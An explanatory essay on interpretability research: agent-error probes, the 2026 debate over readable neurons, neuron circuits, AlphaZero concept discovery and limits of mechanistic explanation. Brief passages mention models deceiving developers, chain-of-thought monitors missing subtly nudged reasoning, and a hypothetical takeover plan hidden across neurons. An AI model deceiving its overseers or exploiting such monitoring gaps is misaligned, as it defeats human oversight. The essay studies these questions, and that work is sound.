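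"Corrected" also means only that the new action was on the list, not that it helped with the task. A much simpler program could compare each action with the list and make the agent choose again if it isn't there. This would catch every invented action, in any format, without access to the model's activations. The internal analysis produced a real but fragile improvement, and its advantage over the simpler program is that the probe gives a warning before the agent writes anything. That could be more useful for failures that no program can check.

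### Reading the text or looking inside

For long tasks, the written reasoning is probably the better place to start. The model has to write down intermediate results that it can't work out in a single pass, and resampling shows that some of its sentences greatly change the outcome. Macar and colleagues, citing Emmons and colleagues, argue that in complex scenarios a model needs to state its goals and conclusions to reason about them. Suppressing the J-space also hurt Claude's maths much less when Claude could write out its working.

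The argument is weaker when the model can do the important step in one pass. Claude can do arithmetic silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and the web agent's mistake was partly predictable before it wrote a word. The argument is also weaker when an influence affects many sentences slightly. A person or program monitoring chains of thought for deception might look for a false statement, but nudged reasoning may not contain one. Resampling can expose such an influence, but usually only if the researcher already suspects it and knows which hint or name to change. Resampling also takes too much compute to run on every response, so Macar and colleagues recommend it for later analysis instead of live monitoring.

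Internal methods would be most valuable where the text omits the cause and nobody knows what to look for, but so far there is little evidence that they work there. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural safety measures are not robust to a model that deceives its developers, but they also doubt whether current internal methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. Aghzal and colleagues add that the field has no benchmark for agents. Researchers can't tell whether an internal explanation of a failure is correct without cases where they already know the cause.

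## The 2026 dispute over whether single neurons are readable

Attribution graphs replace a model's MLPs with a trained substitute because most researchers had given up on reading individual neurons. Learned features also have problems. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a review of the field on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that teams extracting features from the same model got different results, and that a feature labelled "God" might activate on any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

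On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. His working hypothesis is that most neurons have one recognisable function and that researchers can study them without first untangling the network. He helped establish the view he now rejects. He and Chris Olah found the circuit that introduced the field to superposition, and he started the OpenAI project that in 2023 judged only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable.

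In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi collected reactions to the essay. One OpenAI employee thought it might one day count as a major moment in scientific history, while interpretability researchers were generally calmer.

### A cat-and-car neuron that responds to V shapes

The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this as a sign that the network used one neuron to represent two unrelated concepts. Cammarata looked at the images again and concluded that the neuron responds to a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that pool tables also activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that V-shaped flames activate it too, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

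The extra images matter because "V shape" makes a prediction about flames and snails that could have been wrong, while "cats and cars" makes none. We can't tell from one neuron how often researchers made this mistake, but Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. He suspects people miss such neurons because they describe what they see in nouns.

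Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs. They took this to mean the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, for later neurons to recover. Such storage is useful only if something reads the combination, and Cammarata now says nothing does. He knows of no other published circuit that looks like this kind of storage.

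The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed even worse, with almost no readable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. When he added improvements that later designers had made for other reasons, while keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

His best evidence against superposition comes from training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks overlap unrelated features because they have too few neurons, the smallest versions should have the strangest mixtures of features. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. The experiment directly varies the supposed cause of superposition, but he decided himself what counted as readable, and the network only classifies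 images.

### Several meanings that grew from one

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training, extends to related patterns, and then extends from those to others. In his main example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would find no connection between "iy" and "do it yourself", because those two letters never appear together in the phrase.

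Under superposition, two things can share a neuron simply because they rarely occur together, so a researcher can learn almost nothing about one from the other, whereas under recursive generalization they share a neuron because the network treats them as related, and a researcher can hope to work out how. Cammarata allows that some confusing neurons may have other causes, and he lists poor tools, poor explanations based on those tools, networks that learned badly, and superposition.

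Some apparent mixtures have a simple explanation. thezvi quotes his account of a neuron in a frontier language model that was mostly active on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, which makes text unrecognisable to a human reader. He decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", and the Bengali had the same explanation.

Other examples are harder to check. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and IBTimes UK reports that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The history of the "iy" neuron explains how two patterns came to share it, but a researcher who sees the neuron active still can't tell which pattern is present. Cammarata would count it as one neuron with a few grouped meanings and thinks the reason for the grouping matters more than the count. That is a sensible way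 to study a neuron, but it also makes it easier to classify a neuron as having one job. People can find a link between almost any two things, so a proposed link needs a test it could fail, such as predicting the neuron's activations on new text.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

Cammarata contrasts the 1.7% from 2023 with preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He estimates that about 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with both positive and negative activations has two poles.

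thezvi points out that this is not a like-for-like improvement. The 2023 figure is for GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and counts whole neurons. If a neuron were positive for French text and negative for web addresses, it would have two clean poles but would not have one meaning. The standard changed too. The 2023 project had a language model write an explanation of each neuron and scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. Judging whether a neuron's strongest examples belong together is a different test, and probably an easier one.

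Returning to GPT-2 XL removes one of these differences. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the model's 307,200 neurons have just one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is only about four percentage points, so the main uncertainty is in judging what counts as one meaning. The new figure doesn't show how much of the rise from 1.7% comes from better tools and how much from the change of standard.

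The result also depends on the audit's cut-off for ignoring weak activations. One neuron in the essay activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on other sea voyages and steam engines, so lowering the cut-off turns it from a Titanic neuron into something vaguer. The audit can also make neurons look messier than they are. Its tool looked only at the preceding text, so it marked some of the Titanic neuron's activations as unrelated, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata warns against treating the score as precise, and says he kept it because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

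### What the companion paper measured

On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of the model's MLP layers consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. One additional expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

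The researchers first tested how many neurons matter on a given token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's average loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that the model doesn't rely mainly on thousands of small contributions per token, which labels based on strong activations would miss. But the test doesn't show whether anyone can understand the remaining neurons. A small rise in average loss can also hide more serious damage to particular abilities, and Tigges and colleagues devote part of the paper to restoring reasoning after this kind of removal.

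They then traced which earlier parts of the model drove each neuron and which later parts used its output, and grouped the neuron's activations into "modes" with similar circuits. Grouping by circuit is more informative than comparing texts because two passages that look unrelated to a person can still produce the same effect in the model. Most neurons had either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest. One neuron's main mode, for instance, is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

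Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a description of each, and the researchers tested whether those descriptions predicted activations. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this test easy, because a judge would still pick out most Titanic passages if the Titanic neuron's description were just "ships". To show that a description is precise, the test would need to include near misses, such as passages about the Lusitania.

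Simulation is a harder test because the judge must estimate the neuron's activation token by token. Removing a neuron makes the model's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and that at most 0.008 of this can be undone. The simulation would then undo about 0.0058, or 58% of the total damage. The 73% figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active.

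The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence of understanding than recognising familiar examples, since the text is new. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that how impressive all such results are depends on the choice of text, because interpretability is meant to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

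Goodfire sells interpretability, so it would benefit if neurons proved readable. IBTimes UK reported that the company was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026. Goodfire also published the essay and the companion paper itself. For both reasons, evidence from other groups is especially useful.

### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers at Transluce and Stanford had already found that neurons were a better starting point than most of the field assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared circuits made of neurons with circuits made of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The task was to match a verb to its subject, as in "The parents are". They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right form ("are") to the wrong one ("is"). To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation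 and calculated:

faithfulness = (score with the circuit − score with nothing) / (score of the full model − score with nothing)

"Nothing" means that every component has its average activation. Suppose the full model scores 6, the model with nothing scores 1, and the circuit alone scores 5.5. Faithfulness is (5.5 − 1) / (6 − 1) = 0.9. The researchers also removed the circuit and kept everything else. If the score then fell to 1.5, the same formula would give 0.1, meaning that little of the behaviour survives outside the circuit. A perfect circuit would give 1 when kept alone and 0 when removed.

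About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both, which made neuron circuits as small and faithful as SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons favoured SAEs because they used the MLP's output, which already mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Circuits built from that output needed about 100 times as many components as circuits built from the neurons. A better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap. Neurons are also part of the model, so there is no reconstruction error to correct.

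The researchers then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder. They found 257 influential neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups much like the ones in Haiku, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Strengthening or suppressing five of the groups changed the answer as expected. For example, the model named the capitals of other states when the Texas group was suppressed. The sixth group, for the concept of a state, had no effect on the top answer.

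Changing the strength of one neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 questions of the same type as this prompt. This is direct evidence that a single neuron can control one step of a two-step inference.

The other labels match their groups less clearly. The automatic description of one neuron in the Dallas group is mainly about Houston, and a neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" is described as detecting words ending in "un". The researchers could see what these neurons contributed because they knew the question and could test the groups. The explanation omits another 234 influential neurons.

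Both tasks start from a behaviour that people chose. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead used ten million prompts to search the same Llama model for "communities", groups of neurons that repeatedly influence predictions together. They counted a community as explaining part of a prediction only if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and keeping it while removing nearly all other neurons in the same layers left the prediction almost unchanged.

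One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". The six neurons are in six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. On prompts ending in "an", removing the six produced a median KL divergence of 4.99 from the original prediction. The median was 0.053 when the researchers removed every neuron in those layers except the six and four others that are important on a large share of all prompts.

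Results this clear were uncommon. On 10.3% of new prompts, some community of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer. Only 3.3% of prompts had a community that explained twelve or more of the model's 32 layers. In a smaller comparison, communities with shuffled neurons reached about 3%, compared with 10% for real ones, so chance does not explain most of the effect. The method covers only the last token of each prompt and can miss communities even there, so 10.3% isn't an upper limit on what neurons can explain.

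Of the communities that the researchers classified, 42.3% involved completing common phrases such as "each other", while 3.7% involved retrieving facts and computing. Small groups of neurons seem to suit frequent, precise choices, but there is much less evidence that they suit extended reasoning. The study is also less independent than the work of Arora and colleagues, since all five authors are at Goodfire.

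### Larger models need more neurons for each token

Goodfire's removal test covered one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study found how many neurons had to remain on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%.

In the four families of ordinary (non-expert) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. The other families showed smaller increases:

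| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

This is consistent with the claim that each neuron is readable. Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, and such models might well need more of them at once. AI agents could also label every neuron once and reuse the labels. But explaining a particular answer becomes more work, because someone has to account for how 286,000 neurons combined to produce one token.

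inneratom-ai also questions how far the result for Goodfire's model depends on its design. The 92.2% excludes the shared expert, which the researchers left intact. Counting it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts seemed unusually selective, but much of this came from the router having already sorted the tokens into similar groups. The study didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends less on the token.

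The group is little known, and this was its first post on the forum LessWrong. All the models are open, so other researchers can repeat the measurements, and they should before relying on the exact figures. The group has invited criticism from Goodfire and plans its own test of the 90% claim.

### What superposition could still explain

Even if most neurons have one main job, features may still overlap elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons but a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so the patterns the neurons add to the stream must overlap to some degree. Neurons with one main job would let researchers avoid this problem when studying MLPs, but not when studying what attention heads read from the stream.

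Superposition could also occur in the weak activations. A neuron might represent the Titanic when it is strongly active, while its weak activations, combined with those of many other neurons, encode unrelated information. Labels based on the strongest examples would not show this. The removal test limits how much such a code could contribute to predictions on average, but the code could still matter on rare inputs.

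The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* stored more features than they had dimensions, so superposition is possible in principle. The evidence against it is strongest for InceptionV1, where Cammarata could vary the size of the network and look for the predicted mixtures. For language models, the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that polysemantic neurons are less common than researchers thought and that finding one isn't good evidence of superposition. Cammarata accepts that recursive generalization may not hold everywhere, but says it only needs to hold often enough for researchers to study neurons directly.

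### How much of a model researchers understand

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation that works on AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His remark appears in *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review. The gap between his figure and Cammarata's 90% looks like a huge disagreement about the same quantity, but the published estimates count different things:

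| Estimate | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with a good enough automatic explanation in 2023 |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Sampled neurons with one main meaning in 2026 |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles with one main job |
| 10.3% | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts on which a small group of neurons explains at least one layer's contribution |
| Under 0.01% | Top models | Hilton's estimate of the inner workings that researchers understand |

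Cammarata and Hilton could both be right. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, so a researcher could label nearly every neuron and still have examined almost none of the ways they interact. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring understanding, so Hilton's figure is best read as a judgement that the field has barely started.

In the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He was speaking before the companion paper came out. Tigges and colleagues have since published measurements that answer part of his complaint that the essay is a hunch. They haven't answered his complaint about the underlying problems, because they tested neurons one at a time. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Cammarata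 conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Why a label for every neuron would not explain the computation

Nanda gives a deliberately absurd example of the problem of combinations. According to Hindustan Times, he says a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone reading the two labels would miss the plan even though both labels were correct.

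A simpler invented case shows why. Suppose a network decides whether to refund a purchase. Neuron A outputs 1 if the product is broken, and neuron B outputs 1 if the customer bought it more than 30 days ago. One version of the network approves the refund if A − B is at least 1, and another if A + B is at least 1. For a broken product bought two months ago, the first total is 0 and the second is 2, so only the second version approves the refund. The neurons have the same labels in both versions, which differ only in how they combine the neurons' outputs. The two conflicting explanations of the networks that reorder five objects also described single neurons but not how the networks combined them.

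Redundancy makes combinations of neurons harder to study in a language model. In the community for "an", removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect because the others compensated. In another community, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Shilov and colleagues could tell these arrangements apart only by removing different combinations of neurons, and six neurons already have 64 possible subsets.

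On the subject–verb task, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 most influential neurons and needed about 100,000 connections between them to get above 80% faithfulness. Like attribution graphs, neuron labels don't explain attention.

Cammarata answers that each neuron researchers explain limits what its neighbours can be doing, as in a crossword, so explaining the whole network may be easier than finding only the parts they care about. He adds that a concept such as deception may consist of smaller parts that nobody would think to look for in advance. The strongest version of his argument is that studying neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative.

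The companion paper takes a step in that direction by describing each neuron through the circuits around it. But Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better methods for grouping neurons and describing each group automatically. Those groups would be abstractions that researchers impose on the network, much like the learned features that reading single neurons was meant to replace. They would need the same tests.

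## Whether expert judgement can be described as mechanism, in chess and medicine

Researchers label neurons and groups of neurons with human vocabulary, but a network may not divide its task the way people do. Chess is a good place to compare human concepts with a network's. Players have named and taught their concepts for centuries, although a strong player often sees that a move is right before being able to say why. The best programs are far stronger than any person, so they may depend on concepts that nobody has named.

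Most of the evidence comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result. To pick a move, a search procedure runs the network on many possible continuations. Although the network isn't a transformer, each of its 20 main layers adds its output to its input, as a transformer's layers do, so researchers can study the activations of both in much the same way.

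### Human concepts in a program that never saw a human game

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's network. They needed a label for every position, so they defined each concept as a formula. The formula for "bishop pair", for example, gives 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They wrote 116 formulas themselves and took others, such as king safety, mobility and threats, from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine.

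The researchers trained a separate probe for each concept, layer and stage of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and tested it on 30,000 others. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, accuracy rose through the first ten or so layers and then levelled off. Probes on the raw position or on the untrained network did much worse, so the improvement came from what the network had learned.

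The researchers also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the pieces on the board. By about step 128,000, the piece values they obtained this way were close to the ones beginners learn. King safety and mobility began to matter later than the piece count. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, reached a similar conclusion by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He did this before seeing the other results, so his judgement is a useful independent check.

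In 12 of the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors, it favoured White more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to look ahead a little. The network represented something close to the human concept, but used it for a different purpose.

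The match also has limits. As AlphaZero became stronger, Stockfish's measure of threats first became easier to predict from its activations and then harder. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into factors without using human labels, and they couldn't explain most of the factors in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a chess-playing transformer with 270 million parameters. Human concepts could be read from the early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. They describe the deeper representations as "alien", but accuracy could also fall because the network has already used the concept to choose a move and no longer keeps it in a form that a probe can read.

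Different training runs can also produce different preferences. In a common opening, two runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, while two others preferred a different reply, with probabilities of 86% and 89%. Human experts consider the two replies equally good. An explanation of one network's choice would therefore not predict another's. The addition networks varied in a similar way, using the same method with different frequencies.

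### Extracting concepts that have no name

Probes can only find concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that players might not know. They started from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The versions were 75 rating points apart, which means the stronger one should score about 61% of the available points in a match, so a disagreement might reflect something that AlphaZero had learned late in training.

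For each position, the search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the activations that is higher along the preferred line:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻(t) is the activation after t moves of a worse line. As an invented example, suppose these activations are (2, 5) and (4, 1). The direction (0, 1) satisfies the inequality because it gives 5 for the preferred line and 1 for the worse one, but (1, 0) fails because it gives 2 and 4. If the point of a plan is to avoid something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also keep v sparse by minimising the sum of its absolute values, a method many SAEs use to keep their features sparse.

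This produced many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar, and the researchers filtered them in two stages:

1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it to copy the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. It had to learn more than it did from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
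2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and again using grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate result however many directions they used. This removed another 27.1%.

About 24 of every 1,000 candidate concepts passed the teachability test, and 17 or 18 of those also passed the novelty test. Passing the novelty test means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. It doesn't show that no player knows the concept, since players may understand an idea that rarely comes up in their games.

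### Four grandmasters and about a hundred puzzles

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied the same puzzles alongside the lines AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

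| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The fourth player's final score is slightly uncertain. The journal article gives an increase of 6 percentage points, which doesn't fit 7 of 15. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives a final score of 44%, which would be 7 of 16.

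Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles give a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the result is less certain than reported.

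It is harder to say what the players learned. The researchers acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's lines may have encouraged them to look for surprising moves in general, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. The puzzles also varied in difficulty. The networks in the teachability test had a comparison group that learned from random positions, but the grandmasters had none, so they might have improved just as much by studying AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts. The study is reasonable evidence that top players can learn from a few examples to choose more of AlphaZero's moves, but weaker evidence that they acquired the concepts the vectors represent. It didn't test whether they play better chess.

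### A concept passed on by example

The players never saw a name or a description for any concept. One of their puzzles shows why a description would have been hard to write. The grandmaster wanted to move a bishop directly to e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, and AlphaZero could then give up its queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop worth six points together. This leaves White better, but White would be losing if the pawn were not on h6.

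In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster missed both ideas at first, then improved from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4 on this concept. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving piece placement. That description would fit much good chess, and they admit it may not be clear what the two puzzles have in common.

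The researchers also compared the vector with human-labelled concepts and found a link to space, meaning the area of the board a player controls. Such links relate a new concept to familiar ones but don't define it. The vector can be used to find more positions that fit the concept, and people can learn the concept from examples, but neither the vector nor the examples describe the steps the network uses to recognise those positions. The study therefore located part of AlphaZero's judgement and apparently taught some of it to people, without describing it as a mechanism.

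### A signal that a laboratory can measure

In medicine, a model's judgement may depend on something people can measure directly. In early 2026 Goodfire and Prima Mente, a company that trains AI models on biological data, reported a candidate biomarker (a measurable sign of disease) for Alzheimer's. They had studied a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths.

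Other researchers can test this finding more easily than one of AlphaZero's concepts, because a laboratory can measure fragment length without the model. But it has not been validated as a diagnostic test. To validate it, researchers would have to test it on new groups of patients from other clinics and rule out differences in age, other illnesses and the handling of blood samples. Even if fragment length proved to be a reliable biomarker, that would explain what the model detects but not why the disease changes fragment length.

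Pafla and colleagues use an invented clinic to show why measurable factors matter to the people who rely on a decision. The clinic decides whether to send patients with chest pain for a same-day heart examination by adding up a score:

score = 1.0 (abnormal heart trace) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause unrelated to the heart)

A clinic might use a score with a threshold of 2 to decide which patients to send for an examination. A patient over 65 with an abnormal heart trace scores 1.5. If a blood test also shows raised troponin, a protein that a damaged heart releases, the score rises to 2.5 and the clinic sends the patient for the examination. A nurse can say that the troponin result changed the decision. Suppose the clinic then replaces the score with a chatbot, and a doctor asks it what would happen if only the troponin result were different. The chatbot might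 answer that this depends on the overall picture, which doesn't tell the doctor whether the decision would change.

The example shows what people can do with a usable explanation, but not that the score makes better decisions. Although a rule with four terms is easy to question, it could miss patients whom an experienced doctor or a large model would identify as ill.

### Can a model be explained through its parts?

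Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that we should expect most judgement to resist this kind of explanation. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain behaviour by adding up neurons. A large model is also a complex system, with countless weak connections, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should study its higher-level patterns. They add that people often can't explain their own choices, such as why they picked one parking space over another. The grandmasters seem to support this point, since they learned from examples that nobody could easily put into words.

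Their strongest argument is that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. The weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers wouldn't need such a large model. A short explanation has to leave out unusual cases, where simple rules fail and many of the risks lie.

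The addition network is an exception, since a three-step procedure covers all 12,769 of its possible questions. But addition already had a short description, and nobody has found one for a good chess position. The argument is also weaker against more modest explanations, because researchers don't need to compress everything a model knows to explain why it answered "Austin". They still need to know when their explanation stops applying, and Hendrycks and Hiscott have better evidence on this point. They describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers spent months finding the components involved in one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components no longer accounted for the behaviour as well.

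Pafla and colleagues' objection to the labels in attribution graphs applies more widely. Neural networks succeeded partly because their designers, unlike the builders of earlier AI systems, didn't have to divide the world into categories in advance. Interpretability researchers then put such categories back. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith uses the term "inscription error" for mistaking an imposed category for a discovery. A good test can catch some of these errors. For example, anyone who assumed that AlphaZero's network evaluates positions the same way Stockfish does would have to explain the 12 positions with the vulnerable queen. But tests can't reveal a category that nobody thought to try.

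Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal steps already amount to an explanation, which researchers can try to extract. They reason that a network must have picked up regularities in its training data if it answers new questions correctly, and that a regularity allows a shorter description than a list of cases. On this view, a faithful explanation has to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

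They also adopt a strict standard, from work by Harding, for saying that an activation represents a property. A probe must be able to read the property from the activation, and removing that information must harm performance. Inserting the information where it doesn't belong must also make the model act as if the property were present. McGrath and colleagues' probes don't meet this standard, and the team acknowledges that its method shows correlation, not causation. The swap that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" comes closer to meeting it.

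The argument from regularity doesn't guarantee a short explanation. Someone who compressed a terabyte of weights to a gigabyte would have found a great deal of structure, but the result would still be as long as about a thousand novels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede several other limits. Networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty shortcuts. Any method builds in assumptions, such as that concepts correspond to directions, which Schut and colleagues also assume. The right level of detail depends on what the explanation is for, since guaranteeing safety requires more precision than roughly adjusting behaviour. Low-level findings also may not combine into a higher-level account.

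They also concede that mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, explains only the model, while people usually deal with a larger system that contains it. In AlphaZero, for example, the network suggests moves and a search chooses one, so even a complete explanation of the network wouldn't explain the choice. The same is true of a web agent that combines a language model with a browser.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's most serious concession concerns what they call alien concepts, which affect a model's behaviour but people can't understand even with help. They conjecture that few or none of these are important, but acknowledge that they offer no argument for this. The grandmasters' progress is mildly encouraging because it suggests that people can learn at least some unfamiliar concepts. But Schut and colleagues had selected those concepts because they could be taught to another network, so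 we can't infer from the results what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

### Marr's levels and what the two sides disagree about

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that understanding a system that processes information requires three levels of analysis. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, apply the levels to AI. They also help to show how much of the dispute over reduction is real:

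| Level | What it asks | Addition network | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and why? | Add two numbers, starting again at 113 | Choose a move that leads to the best result |
| Algorithmic | How does it represent the problem, and what steps does it follow? | Turn numbers into angles, combine them and compare the candidates | Search is known; researchers have found some concepts in the network but few of its steps |
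| Implementational | What carries out the steps? | Matrix multiplications on a computer chip | Matrix multiplications on a computer chip |

Hendrycks and Hiscott use the examples of molecules and weather to argue against starting at the implementational level. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that level is almost completely known already, and they want explanations at the two levels above it. The patterns of activity that Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study belong to one of those two levels, the algorithmic level, because Marr includes representations there. AlphaZero's concept vectors could satisfy both sides. Each is a pattern across many numbers, which researchers found without explaining any individual neurons, and also a structure that the network learned and people can extract.

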